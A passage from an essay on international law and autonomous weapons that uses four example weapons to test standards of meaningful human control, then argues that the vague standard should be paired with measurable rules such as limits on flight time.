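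One legal argument may place the commander's duty closer to the moment of release. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and matching that classification to the actual person or object. Because the duty concerns the actual target, nobody can fulfil it just by describing a type of tank. This is a serious problem for a commander who relies only on the target profile, but it does not establish that a human must do the matching, since a well-tested sensor might be able to.

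### Four weapons

The tank-hunting drone can satisfy the reasonable-commander test if its use is tightly limited. The commander would need recent scouting reports, an area with few vehicles that resemble tanks, and a flight short enough for the reports to stay accurate. The duty of discretion also requires a video link and an operator who can stop each strike. If the enemy jams the link, the drone could continue alone or hold its fire. Directive 3000.09 already requires designers to choose the latter for semi-autonomous weapons, which may not select new targets when they lose contact. Under the same rule, the drone would miss some tanks, but jamming would not turn an L3 weapon into an L5 one.

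The sentry gun fails nearly every standard. Even the trap-gun rule would make its owners liable for each farmer it hit, and the ICRC's proposal would ban it. Yet the UN text might not cover it. That text defines a weapon by its ability to identify, select and engage targets, and if Crootof is right, a tripwire gun does not "select" anything. The least discriminating weapon would then be exempt because it is too simple. States could close this gap by applying the ban to any device that a person's presence triggers, which is roughly how the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines defines a mine.

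A gun that defends a ship against missiles is the best case for allowing a machine to fire alone. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves no time for deliberation. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that such weapons are easier to control than newer ones because the operator is on the spot, understands the surroundings and can switch the weapon off, and because its simple target profile makes it fairly clear what might trigger it. Since no one is inside a missile, neither mercy nor dignity requires a human at the moment of firing. Both could matter if the gun mistook an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did with the British Tornado. The person supervising the gun therefore protects people mostly by knowing which aircraft are near and switching the gun off before anything comes into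 range.

An AI target list that a person approves looks like the safest of the four, because a human decides on every target. For the same reason, it is usually not an autonomous weapon in law, and most of the proposed rules do not apply to it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm research institute, distinguishes autonomous weapons, which carry out the attack, from decision-support systems, which can help at several earlier stages, but adds that the distinction can blur in practice. If software sends its list directly to armed drones and an officer can switch off the approval step, the whole network is arguably *capable* of attacking without human intervention, which would bring it within the UN description. EJIL: Talk! warns that the UN wording may even cover sensors and analysis software that only sometimes contribute to an attack.

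Whether approval of the list amounts to control depends on how and when the reviewer gives it. A reviewer who accepts proposals one at a time is at L3, below Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, and one who does so out of automation bias is also close to Roff and Moyes's example of a person pressing a button without understanding. The reviewer needs independent evidence, time and authority, but the timing of the approval also matters. If the reviewer approves a name at nine in the morning and a missile arrives at midnight, the approval is at best a decision at launch. Somebody would have to review the target again shortly before the strike to satisfy the duty of discretion.

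### Is the standard too vague to bind anyone?

Critics say that states can all endorse human control because each may decide what it means. The UN talks partly support this criticism. Türkiye accepted the wording while declaring that it changed nothing, and the American word "appropriate" can fit almost any practice the Pentagon considers sensible.

The usual reply is that law often works with open standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, and commanders must take feasible precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm. Nobody can define these standards fully in advance, but courts can still recognise a drunk driver or an indiscriminate barrage. Clear cases of human control, or its absence, can be recognised in the same way. For example, a sentry gun that its owners have forgotten about is not under meaningful control by any reasonable definition.

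This reply is right that a vague term can bind, but it leaves out how vague terms become clearer. "Reasonable care" has a fairly definite meaning because judges have applied it in thousands of cases that the losing side could not avoid. International courts seldom review how an army chose a target, and the army usually holds the evidence. The armies that the standard is supposed to restrain would therefore do much to define it through their own practice. Crootof argued in 2016 that the imprecision of "meaningful human control" helps states agree on it, but that a loose reading could even weaken existing law. Crootof therefore proposed that the rules of humanitarian law should set a minimum for any interpretation.

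A better approach would combine the standard with precise rules for what can be measured. CCW members have done this before. Their 1996 rules on mines require at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allow no more than one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days. Rules for autonomous weapons could similarly set a maximum flight time, a maximum number of strikes per launch, or a minimum number of successful tests. No single figure would be right everywhere, since thirty minutes of flight might be acceptable over an empty sea but too long over a road full of refugees. Still, a commander who exceeded the limit could not defend himself by saying that the control had been appropriate.
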